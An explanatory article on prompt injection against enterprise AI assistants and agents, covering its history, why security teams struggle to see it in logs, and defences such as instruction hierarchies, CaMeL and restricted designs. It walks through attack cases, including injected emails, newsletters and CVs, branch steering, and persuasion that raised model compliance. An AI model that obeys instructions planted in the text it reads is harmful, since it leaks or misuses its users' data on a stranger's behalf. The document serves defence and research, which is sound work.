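# Prompt injection against enterprise AI applications and the traces it leaves in security logs

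## What prompt injection is and what a security operations centre can see

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI application follow instructions its owner or user did not intend. The text may come from the person using the application or from an email, document or web page that the application reads. The attacker often needs no password or malicious file. Companies now connect language models (programs that generate text by predicting how a given text continues) to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, so a few injected sentences can lead to a deleted folder or a leaked contract. The company's security staff have to detect these attacks, and they work mostly from logs.

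An AI application is software that passes text to a language model and uses the output, such as an email assistant or the support bot on a shop's website. The model only turns text into more text, while ordinary code fetches the messages, checks who the user is and displays the answer. An agent is an AI application that carries out actions over several steps and uses the result of each step to choose the next. To move a business trip, for example, it might search the mailbox for the booking, look up other flights and write to the airline.

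The model acts through tool calls, which are requests for the application to run a function, such as searching mail or deleting a file. The model's output names the function and the values to pass to it, and the application's code runs the function with whatever permissions the application has. Some assistants use the login of the employee who is using them. Others use a service account, which is a login that belongs to software and has its own permissions.

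Those permissions are usually wider than any one task requires. An assistant may be able to read and send any mail in an account, but summarising the morning's messages requires it to read only a dozen of them and send none. The actions and data that the task requires are the application's intended scope, and an injection can push the application outside that scope without exceeding its permissions.

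### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted odd results from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside had asked it to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an order to drop the task and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

The next day, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that developers were already building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed and sending the result as one string. Anyone who could type into the product could therefore rewrite its instructions. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the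 database behind it. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its own instructions and threaten the president.

Willison's post popularised the term "prompt injection", but Willison (2025) later traced the coinage to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company described the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and made the matter public on 22 September. Preamble has an interest in being first, but its dates are specific, and they place its private report ten days before the tweet.

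All of these were cases of direct injection, in which the person using the application types the injected text. This limits the damage somewhat, since many such users are attacking only their own session. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described a more serious version, which it called indirect prompt injection, where the attacker places instructions in content that an application later retrieves. The paper showed that these instructions could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. The user is then the victim, and the attacker may never have had access to the system.

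Suppose an employer asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate adds a line to their CV telling the model to approve it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) to show data turning into an instruction. This can happen because current models enforce no boundary between the two inside a prompt.

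Definitions of prompt injection vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model, which excludes direct injection. The broader definition, which includes direct injection, is more useful to a security team because a customer who manipulates a support bot is an outsider to the company, even though the customer is the bot's user.

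### Injection and jailbreaking

Many people also use "prompt injection" for jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its safety rules, for instance by giving instructions for making a weapon. A March 2024 post in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) uses the term only for attacks on applications that combine trusted text written by the developer with untrusted text from elsewhere. Jailbreaking targets the model's safety filters, and its most common consequence is an embarrassing screenshot. Prompt injection targets the application, so the harm depends on what the application can do. Making a translation app talk like a pirate harms nobody, but an attacker could get an assistant with access to private email to reveal those messages.

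Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Chat products often keep some of their safety rules in the developer's prompt, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat some defences against injection. But the distinction matters when choosing a detector. Willison warned that a product trained on known jailbreaks may block a request for napalm recipes but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. The second request would be legitimate if it came from the user, and is an attack only because a third party wrote it.

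Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024, Willison described a chatbot that someone else had built on the documentation for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. The search had retrieved a sample command from the documentation that asked for a gerbil, and the model followed it. A real injection in a security team's logs is therefore not necessarily evidence of a crime.

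### Eight stages from request to answer

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical request to an application built on a large language model (LLM) into eight numbered stages, plus a side stage labelled 3\*. The two main parts of the scheme are the model and a client, which is the code that coordinates everything else. The client reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside data and functions, though Zhang, Wang and colleagues say their argument does not depend on that protocol. The table below lists the stages and the entry points the paper assigns to prompt injection.

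| Stage | What happens | Outside text that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user submits a request | Instructions the user types |
| 2 | The client asks which tools are available | Text in the tool service's reply |
| 3 | The client sends the model a combined prompt | User text and tool output, now part of the prompt |
| 3\* | The model draws on document stores, search systems or memory | Instructions in the retrieved material |
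| 4 | The model produces an interim answer and a plan of tool calls | None in this scheme |
| 5 | The client runs the chosen tools and gathers the results | Instructions in the results, such as the body of an email |
| 6 | The client assembles a final prompt | The same results, now part of the prompt |
| 7 | The model produces the final response | None in this scheme |
| 8 | The client delivers the response to the user | None in this scheme |

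An employee might ask an email assistant to summarise the unread mail. The request enters at stage 1, and by stage 4 the model has planned a call to the mail-reading tool. The client runs the tool at stage 5 and retrieves the messages, including one from a stranger that contains an instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that stages 3, 3\*, 4 and 5 can repeat, and through this loop the stranger's message returns to the model as part of the next prompt. The next plan then contains a tool call the employee never asked for, and the client runs that too. The employee may still receive a good summary at stage 8.

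So the text enters at one point and takes effect at another, perhaps several rounds later. The gap can be longer still if the application has a memory. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection copied into memory can persist across sessions. It would then re-enter at stage 3\*, even if nobody had sent anything suspicious that day.

The scheme is a generalised picture from a position paper, not from a survey of products. Real applications use different subsets of the stages. A simple translation service, for example, has no tools or document store, so an attacker has few opportunities outside stages 1 and 3. Not every injected instruction takes effect. Researchers who test this report an attack success rate, the share of injection attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

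### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. It is often separate from the staff who run those systems. David S writes in another NCSC post, *To SOC or not to SOC?* (2023), that a SOC usually has analysts who sort through alerts, engineers who maintain the tools, some managers and sometimes a group that studies current threats.

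A security operations centre's main tool is a SIEM, short for security information and event management. It gathers telemetry, the records that systems emit about their own activity, from firewalls, laptops, servers and applications. Combining these records is difficult. One product may label the source of a connection "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and timestamps from different time zones have to be aligned before anyone can put events in order. Some systems may also be left out. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, which leaves the SIEM with no record of what happens on the other two.

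Once the SIEM has collected the records, it can apply a fixed rule or compare activity with a baseline, which is a record or model of normal behaviour. For example, a fixed rule might raise an alert whenever one account fails to log in ten times within five minutes. This rule is easy to write and explain, and it catches someone guessing passwords quickly, but it misses someone who guesses nine times and then waits. It also raises a false alert when a backup program keeps retrying a password that expired overnight.

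A baseline starts from the account's own history. Suppose an accountant mistypes a password about twice a week, always on weekday mornings from the office. Four failures at three on a Sunday morning from another country would not trigger the fixed rule, but they differ sharply from the account's past activity. Security teams call activity that departs from the baseline a behavioural anomaly, whether or not it is malicious. The accountant may just be working to a deadline while on holiday, and an analyst can often find out by asking.

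Any detection method makes two kinds of mistake. A false negative is an attack that raises no alert, and a false positive is an alert with no attack behind it. Researchers measure false negatives through recall, the share of attacks that a detector flags, and false positives through the false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. An analyst's experience during a shift is closer to precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, which also depends on prevalence, the share of all events that are attacks. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, teams more often collect too much than too little, and the many false positives that result lead to "alert fatigue", in which analysts miss important alerts or respond to them late.

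### A valid login and a permitted action

Rules and baselines work best when some part of an attack looks wrong, such as a bad password, a strange network or an unknown program. Skilled intruders try to avoid such signs, for example by "living off the land", which means using the legitimate tools already present in a system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends baselines as one way to detect this activity, but acknowledges that it is hard to identify and often succeeds.

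Prompt injection makes the problem worse. An intruder who lives off the land still has to break in, which may leave traces. With indirect injection, the attacker sends an email without breaking in. The application then acts as a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C argues that this is a better comparison than SQL injection, and concludes that once an application can call tools, the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

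If the stranger's message leads the email assistant to find a contract and send it to an outside address, the SIEM might receive a successful login by the service account, a mailbox search and a sent message. The login comes from the usual server with valid credentials, so it wouldn't trigger a rule that counts failed logins. The assistant searches mailboxes and sends messages all day, and it has permission to do both. A baseline might flag the unfamiliar recipient, but the assistant also writes to new people whenever its users ask it to. An analyst can't phone the account's user to check the activity, because the account belongs to software, and the employee who requested the summary may have seen only a summary.

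The action was wrong because the instruction came from a stranger's email rather than from the employee, but a login record doesn't show where the instruction came from. David C therefore advises organisations to work out what normal operation looks like and to log enough to recognise departures from it, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. The same post suggests that attackers will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. If an injection works the first time, there is no such warning, and the analyst has to work out whether anyone in the company wanted three ordinary events to happen.

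## Why a language model can be steered by the text it reads

Engineers knew about confused deputies long before anyone connected a language model to a mailbox. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could choose a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. When a customer who had no permission to write to the billing file entered its name as the place for the debugging notes, the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the bills.

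The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry permission to write to it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the notes file instead of a name, and could not pass one for the billing file without holding it.

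This fix is possible because the compiler writes its statistics and its debugging notes at different points in its code, so a programmer can give each the right authority. In discussing prompt injection, the NCSC argues that a language model has no such points.

### Why SQL injection has a cure

Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, and its code places the visitor's input between single quotation marks in a database command. If a visitor types "O'Brien", the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. This usually just produces an error, but someone who knows the database language can type a continuation that the database will run.

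Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before filling in the placeholder, so no surname can change the command. David C notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults.

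A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The developer's instructions, an employee's request and a stranger's email are all tokens in that sequence. A developer can put labels around the email to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model likely to treat the labeled email as data, but does not guarantee it.

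David C mentions research into detecting injections, training models to put instructions ahead of data, and marking the data more clearly. All three approaches try to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. They can make attacks harder, and David C recommends some of them, but warns against filters that block known phrases because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. David C concludes that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

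This argument is based on how models work and is not a proof. The post says only that there is "a good chance" that no full fix will come. A model without a built-in boundary might still learn to ignore nearly every injection, but training can't guarantee that it will ignore all of them, whereas a parameterised query works for every possible surname.

### What the application can reach

The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do, so an engineer can limit it by choosing which tools and data to connect. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three features that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the application fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three features prevents this kind of theft.

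Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of flaw. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound route rather than by making the model harder to fool. These fixes don't help a user who combines tools from several suppliers, because tools that are each safe alone may have all three features when combined.

Source-sink analysis is a more general version of the same idea. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attack needs both a source, which is any route by which the attacker can affect what the system does, and a sink, which is something the system can do that would cause harm if misused. An engineer lists both and checks which sources can reach which sinks. The trifecta covers only data theft, but a sink can be any harmful action, such as deleting mail.

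For example, an employee might ask an assistant that can search the mailbox and send messages to summarise the morning's mail. One message is a caterer's newsletter with a line asking any AI assistant to reply with the date of the office party. After reading the newsletter, the model plans a search for the party and a message to the caterer, and the application runs both, so the caterer learns the date. The newsletter is the source and the sending tool is the sink. The result would be much worse if the line asked for a contract.

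Without the sending tool, the newsletter may fool the model just as easily, and the model may still search for the party, but the application has no function for sending the date outside the company. At worst, the date appears in the summary for the employee, who could have looked it up anyway.

This works only if the engineer removes every outbound route. Willison points out that an application can also leak data by loading an image from a web address or showing a link that the user clicks. OpenAI therefore places a check in ChatGPT at the point where data would leave. The check, called Safe Url, looks for cases where information from a conversation would go to a third party, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. Even with no outbound route, the newsletter could still distort the summary.

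Removing the tool also stops the assistant from answering mail. David C suggests a more flexible rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The caterer may write to the employee but may not search the mailbox or send messages in the employee's name, so the assistant may not do those things either once it has read the newsletter. It would keep those abilities for tasks in which it reads only the employee's own words. The rule resembles Tymshare's command for switching between two authorities, and it raises a similar difficulty. Mail from twenty senders comes with twenty sets of rights, and an assistant that reads it all at once would have to work with the rights of the least trusted sender.

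### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies have tried to train models to make this distinction. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses a version that ranks the company that provides the model highest, followed by the application's developer, the user and finally the output of tools, which includes any email that a tool retrieves.

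Guo and colleagues define the ranking exactly. Their definition starts with B, the set of all possible responses. For each role, from the highest rank down, it takes C, the set of responses that satisfy that role's instructions, and replaces B with the overlap B ∩ C. If the overlap is empty, B stays unchanged, so the model ignores the lower-ranked instruction. A developer's order never to reveal a PIN would therefore override a user's request for it. But the definition deals with conflicts, and the caterer's request doesn't obviously conflict with a request for a summary. The model also has to recognise that the employee wouldn't want it to write to the caterer.

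To train for this, Guo and colleagues had one model write, test and revise attacks against another. A short program graded each response, and the defending model, GPT-5-Mini, learned from the grades. The team then paid 127 people to attack the result, with bounties for success. They broke 36.2% of the tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one. A second check on the model's output reduced this to 7.1%. Chat quality fell slightly, with the share of answers judged better than an older OpenAI model's dropping from 71% to 66%.

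Failures on those tasks fell sharply but not to zero. Most of the tasks tested simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the figures do not estimate how often an email assistant would fail. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate also began low and then climbed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise describes the ranking as brittle, citing several evaluations of commercial models.

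### Limits outside the model

The other response leaves the model unchanged and enforces limits in ordinary code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

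| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do | What the design costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text typed by the user can pick the wrong item on the list | Requests that nobody foresaw fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email | The agent can't choose a new action in response to what it finds |
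| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Spoil the answer for its own document | Some tasks don't divide this way |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools; a second reads outside text and has none | Corrupt the values that the second model returns | The planner has to work without seeing the content |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and the application runs it on the outside data | Corrupt values inside the program | The model can't judge whether the results answer the question |
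| Context minimisation | The application turns the user's prompt into a request, then deletes the prompt | Affect the request, but not the wording of the reply | The reply can't draw on details that the request left out |

An employee might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under the second design, the model plans two calls before it opens the calendar, first to read today's entries and then to email the boss's address. An instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or a new recipient, but it can change what the email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little usefulness under this design, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what the messages contain.

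A request such as "reply with the information the sender is asking for" is harder to protect. The stranger's message legitimately determines what the assistant looks for, so an injection could make the assistant search for something sensitive and put it in the reply. The recipient and the sequence of actions would still be exactly as planned. The application could ask the employee to approve each message before it is sent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this would stop many attacks if the employee is vigilant, but they warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

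### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It builds on the dual-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023 and fixes a weakness in it. In the dual-LLM design, the planning model never reads the stranger's email, so instructions in the email can't change the plan. But the plan may need an address from that email, and the second model, which does read it, could return the attacker's address instead. The plan would then run as written and send a document to the wrong person.

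Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. It proceeds as follows:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, asks the second model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
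2. An interpreter, the code that runs the program, fetches the email and attaches tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The second model, which has no tools, extracts an address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter applies a policy, for example that the recipient must be a known contact. If the address is unfamiliar, the application can ask the user.

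*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a small function that receives the proposed tool call, its values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were permissions that a program held, but like Hardy's, they keep the information about authority attached to what the program is using.

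CaMeL therefore provides two protections. Separating the models stops outside text from adding a step to the plan, even if the second model follows the injected instructions. The policies limit what data each step may use, but they are only as good as their rules. Someone has to maintain those rules, and a user who receives too many approval requests may start approving all of them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged both problems and wrote that prompt injection was "not fully solved".

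The policies also reduce usefulness the most. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that face injections. A company that leaves them off has a more useful agent but no check on the address.

### Where the guarantees stop

CaMeL came without a mathematical proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks data that could let a secret escape. They wrote a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They then gave a computer-checked proof that the language has a property called noninterference. For secrets, this means that changing a secret doesn't change what an outsider can observe, apart from whether the program finishes. A programmer can make an exception, but has to write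 it into the program, where a reviewer can see it.

An agent that Garby and colleagues built in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. It was about as useful as CaMeL running without policies, even though the agent's own checks were always on. This suggests that better engineering can recover some of the lost usefulness, at least on one set of simulated tasks. The proof covers how the language enforces a policy, but a company still has to choose the right one.

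CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one read a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted. But it then included a summary of that text in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. An injection in the database could therefore add an email that nobody had asked for.

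Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% figure is low because few of the test attacks exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The separate channels made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models.

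Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when one success in five attempts was enough to count a task as done, and 28% when they had only one attempt.

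Attackers could also exploit the plan's branches. An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to an attacker's site, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker adds no new action to the plan, and the extra checks the researchers tried did not reliably stop the attack.

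A written plan helps security staff because software can check it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent in a security operations centre that may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan first, and if any path lacks the approval, it rejects the plan and returns it to the model for repair. It simplifies loops to make this possible, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

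### The model and the whole system

David C's prediction that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated is about the model. In the same post, he advises developers to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and points them to CaMeL and the design patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues claim that a system can be secure even though its model is not. They don't expect a robust model soon, and note that researchers have worked for over a decade on images that fool image-recognition software without solving the problem.

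How much injected text can do depends on the application's job. A support bot that can only choose among three links can't issue a refund, whatever anyone types. An email can't add actions to an assistant that plans from the employee's request alone, though it may still cause the assistant to send a false or harmful message. But an employee may also tell the assistant to carry out whatever requests are in the morning's emails. Foerster and colleagues describe such tasks, where the untrusted text specifies the actions, as a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading. Separating instructions from data doesn't help there, because the user has asked the application to treat the data as instructions.

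Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. OpenAI has also called such guarantees "challenging", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. A company can still limit the harm by restricting what an assistant can do. If the assistant can accept meeting invitations but cannot send files or write messages, an injected instruction to send a contract will fail, though the employee may end up with an unwanted meeting.

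## How far prompt injection resembles social engineering

OpenAI defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Social engineering means manipulating people into a harmful action, often by posing as someone they trust or by putting them under pressure. Phishing, which uses deceptive emails, is the most familiar kind. Companies have long limited what their support staff can do. For example, a shop may let staff refund small amounts without approval but set a ceiling because some customers will lie to them. If OpenAI's definition is right, companies can protect their AI applications largely as they already protect their employees.

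### OpenAI's case

OpenAI writes in its March 2026 post on agent design that the most effective real prompt injection attacks it has seen increasingly resemble social engineering. Early injections could be as simple as an instruction to AI agents added to a Wikipedia page, and models that had never encountered such text in training often obeyed it. As models improved, attackers began to wrap their instructions in a plausible story.

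The post's example is an email that outside security researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. It read like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Alongside ordinary office tasks, it included instructions to send an employee's personal details to an outside system, and a falseIy reassuring statement that the recipient's AI assistant had permission to do so. The attack worked in 50% of tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. The user's request helped the attacker because it told the assistant to read and check every relevant source. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, and results for one email don't show how often such emails succeed in general.

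Some companies sell "AI firewalls", which sit between an agent and the outside world and try to separate injections from harmless text. OpenAI says these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks that resemble social engineering. A filter might catch a blunt command, but to catch a lie in a follow-up email, it would need information about whether the meeting took place or whether anyone approved the transfer. The email's wording doesn't provide that information, and the filter often has no other source for it.

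OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker, who has some authority from an employer but deals with outsiders who may supply false information. A customer may insist that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm unless the worker pays one, and the worker often can't check the story. The employer writes rules for such cases but expects some customers to get round them. So the payment software caps the refunds a customer can receive, and other software flags messages that look like phishing. Neither control relies on the worker's judgement, so both still work after the worker has believed a lie.

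ChatGPT's equivalent is the Safe Url check, which can prompt the user to confirm before data leaves. OpenAI says confirmation is rarely necessary because the model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, but it publishes no figures. It advises other developers to build the controls a human agent would need in the same position.

### Two objections

The comparison had already drawn criticism. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, just as web scams have not been (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called this misleading because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in how language models work. Users can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. In The Decoder's view, the comparison therefore shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes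 it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do.

OpenAI's March post answers part of this objection. It places most of the responsibility on whoever builds the system, and a refund cap limits a bad refund whether the weakness behind it is human or technical. But the confirmation step still leaves the final decision to a user, who may know no more than the agent about who would receive the data.

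The other objection, which David C points out, is that a model doesn't understand a prompt the way a person does. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that models struggle with context and lack an "interruption reflex". Their essay opens with a drive-through customer who orders a burger and, in the same sentence, tells the worker to hand over the money in the cash drawer. No worker would comply, but language models have obeyed requests that crude.

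Some attacks that work on a model would never work on a person, but the restructuring email might also have fooled a busy employee. OpenAI's comparison fits attacks like that email much better than attacks like the cash-drawer one, and a company has to expect both.

### Persuasion experiments on models

Several experiments show that adding flattery or a famous name to a request affects whether a model grants it, which suggests that the weakness isn't purely technical. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team. In 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini granted requests it should refuse, such as insulting the user, 33.3% of the time without persuasion and 72.0% with it.

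*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study of three newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which reason before they answer. It paired each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone, and ran every combination of model, request, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance with requests for restricted chemical information from 35.3% to 51.3%. Appeals to authority raised it from 25% to 35%. Commitment, in which the user first gets the model to grant an easier request, raised it from 47% to 83%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

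The researchers tentatively attribute this to models learning from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and then from human raters who reward cooperative answers. They call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical", the reverse of The Decoder's verdict. Both views can be partly right. A stranger's text can influence a model because the model has no boundary between instructions and data, and its training on human writing may affect which texts influence it most.

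In these conversations the persuader was the model's own user, so the experiment is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, instead put persuasive text into copies of six popular websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Across six models, 25% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1. When they tailored the text to the user's task, the success rate rose by a factor of up to nearly six. Every attack in the main test also used a known technical trick, so the 25% can't be attributed to persuasion alone.

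*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested email agents with requests that a dishonest person might send to a colleague, without explicit commands to override instructions or fake system messages. Six agents detected every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then adapted new emails to the agents' behaviour and tried one general set on nine further agents. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of these emails and complied with more than 45%. These figures cover the actions the agents chose and the replies they drafted, none of which the test carried out.

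The same study qualifies OpenAI's account of why these emails work. Missed detections were more common when emails framed the request as part of work already under way, though the correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 is perfect). They were less common when emails relied on authority or urgency. When Tan and colleagues replaced the work framing with overt appeals to authority and urgency, the two models they tested caught every email. The plausible business context in OpenAI's example may therefore have mattered more than the claim of permission.

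### One defence or two

If prompt injection is a kind of social engineering, a model that resists one should tend to resist the other. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated payment, shopping and office apps. An attacking model posed as someone the user knew or would trust and tried to talk an agent into sending money or giving away passwords. In a second round, the attacker also put blunt injected commands into the conversation. The figures below show how often the attack succeeded on the Chinese-language tasks.

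| Model | Social engineering alone | With injected commands added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

The added commands made the OpenAI models much easier to exploit and Opus 4.6 harder to exploit. The researchers think Opus recognised the commands and became more suspicious of the whole conversation. They conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting injection are separate abilities. The safety prompt, for example, nearly eliminated the social engineering problem but left the injection problem largely in place.

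The experiment used blunt, older-style injected commands and delivered them in a chat with the attacker, whereas an indirect injection arrives in a document. It therefore doesn't show how these models would handle an email like OpenAI's, in which the command and the cover story are the same text. But a company can't assume that a model that passes a phishing test will also resist injection. The language of the task also matters, since plain social engineering succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 43.1% of the English tasks.

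### Phishing tests on employees

For years, employers have sent their own staff fake phishing emails to measure how many fall for them. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UCSD Health, a large Californian medical centre, over eight monthly tests in 2023. Each employee received one of ten emails in each test. Those who clicked the link saw either an error page or one of four kinds of training, depending on the group the employer had randomly assigned them to.

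In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. This kind of training barely protected employees, although The Decoder is right that users can be trained.

The choice of email had a far larger effect. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. In slides for the Black Hat security conference, the team summed this up as "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" This roughly parallels the results for Tan and colleagues' agents, which also did worse when the request looked like ordinary office business.

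Some employees report suspicious emails as well as avoiding the links in them. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 test emails that a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62% as suspicious. Reporting was concentrated among certain employees. Those who reported one test email had a 43% chance of reporting the next, compared with 4% for everyone else.

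GPT-5 clicked the planted button or link in 13% of Korgul and colleagues' attacks, close to the 12.47% click rate in the university's phishing tests. The two rates are not comparable measures of susceptibility, because the agents had the planted text in front of them as they worked, while employees opened only 35% of the test emails in the campaigns that tracked this. The attacks on GPT-5 also included technical tricks that would mean nothing to a person.

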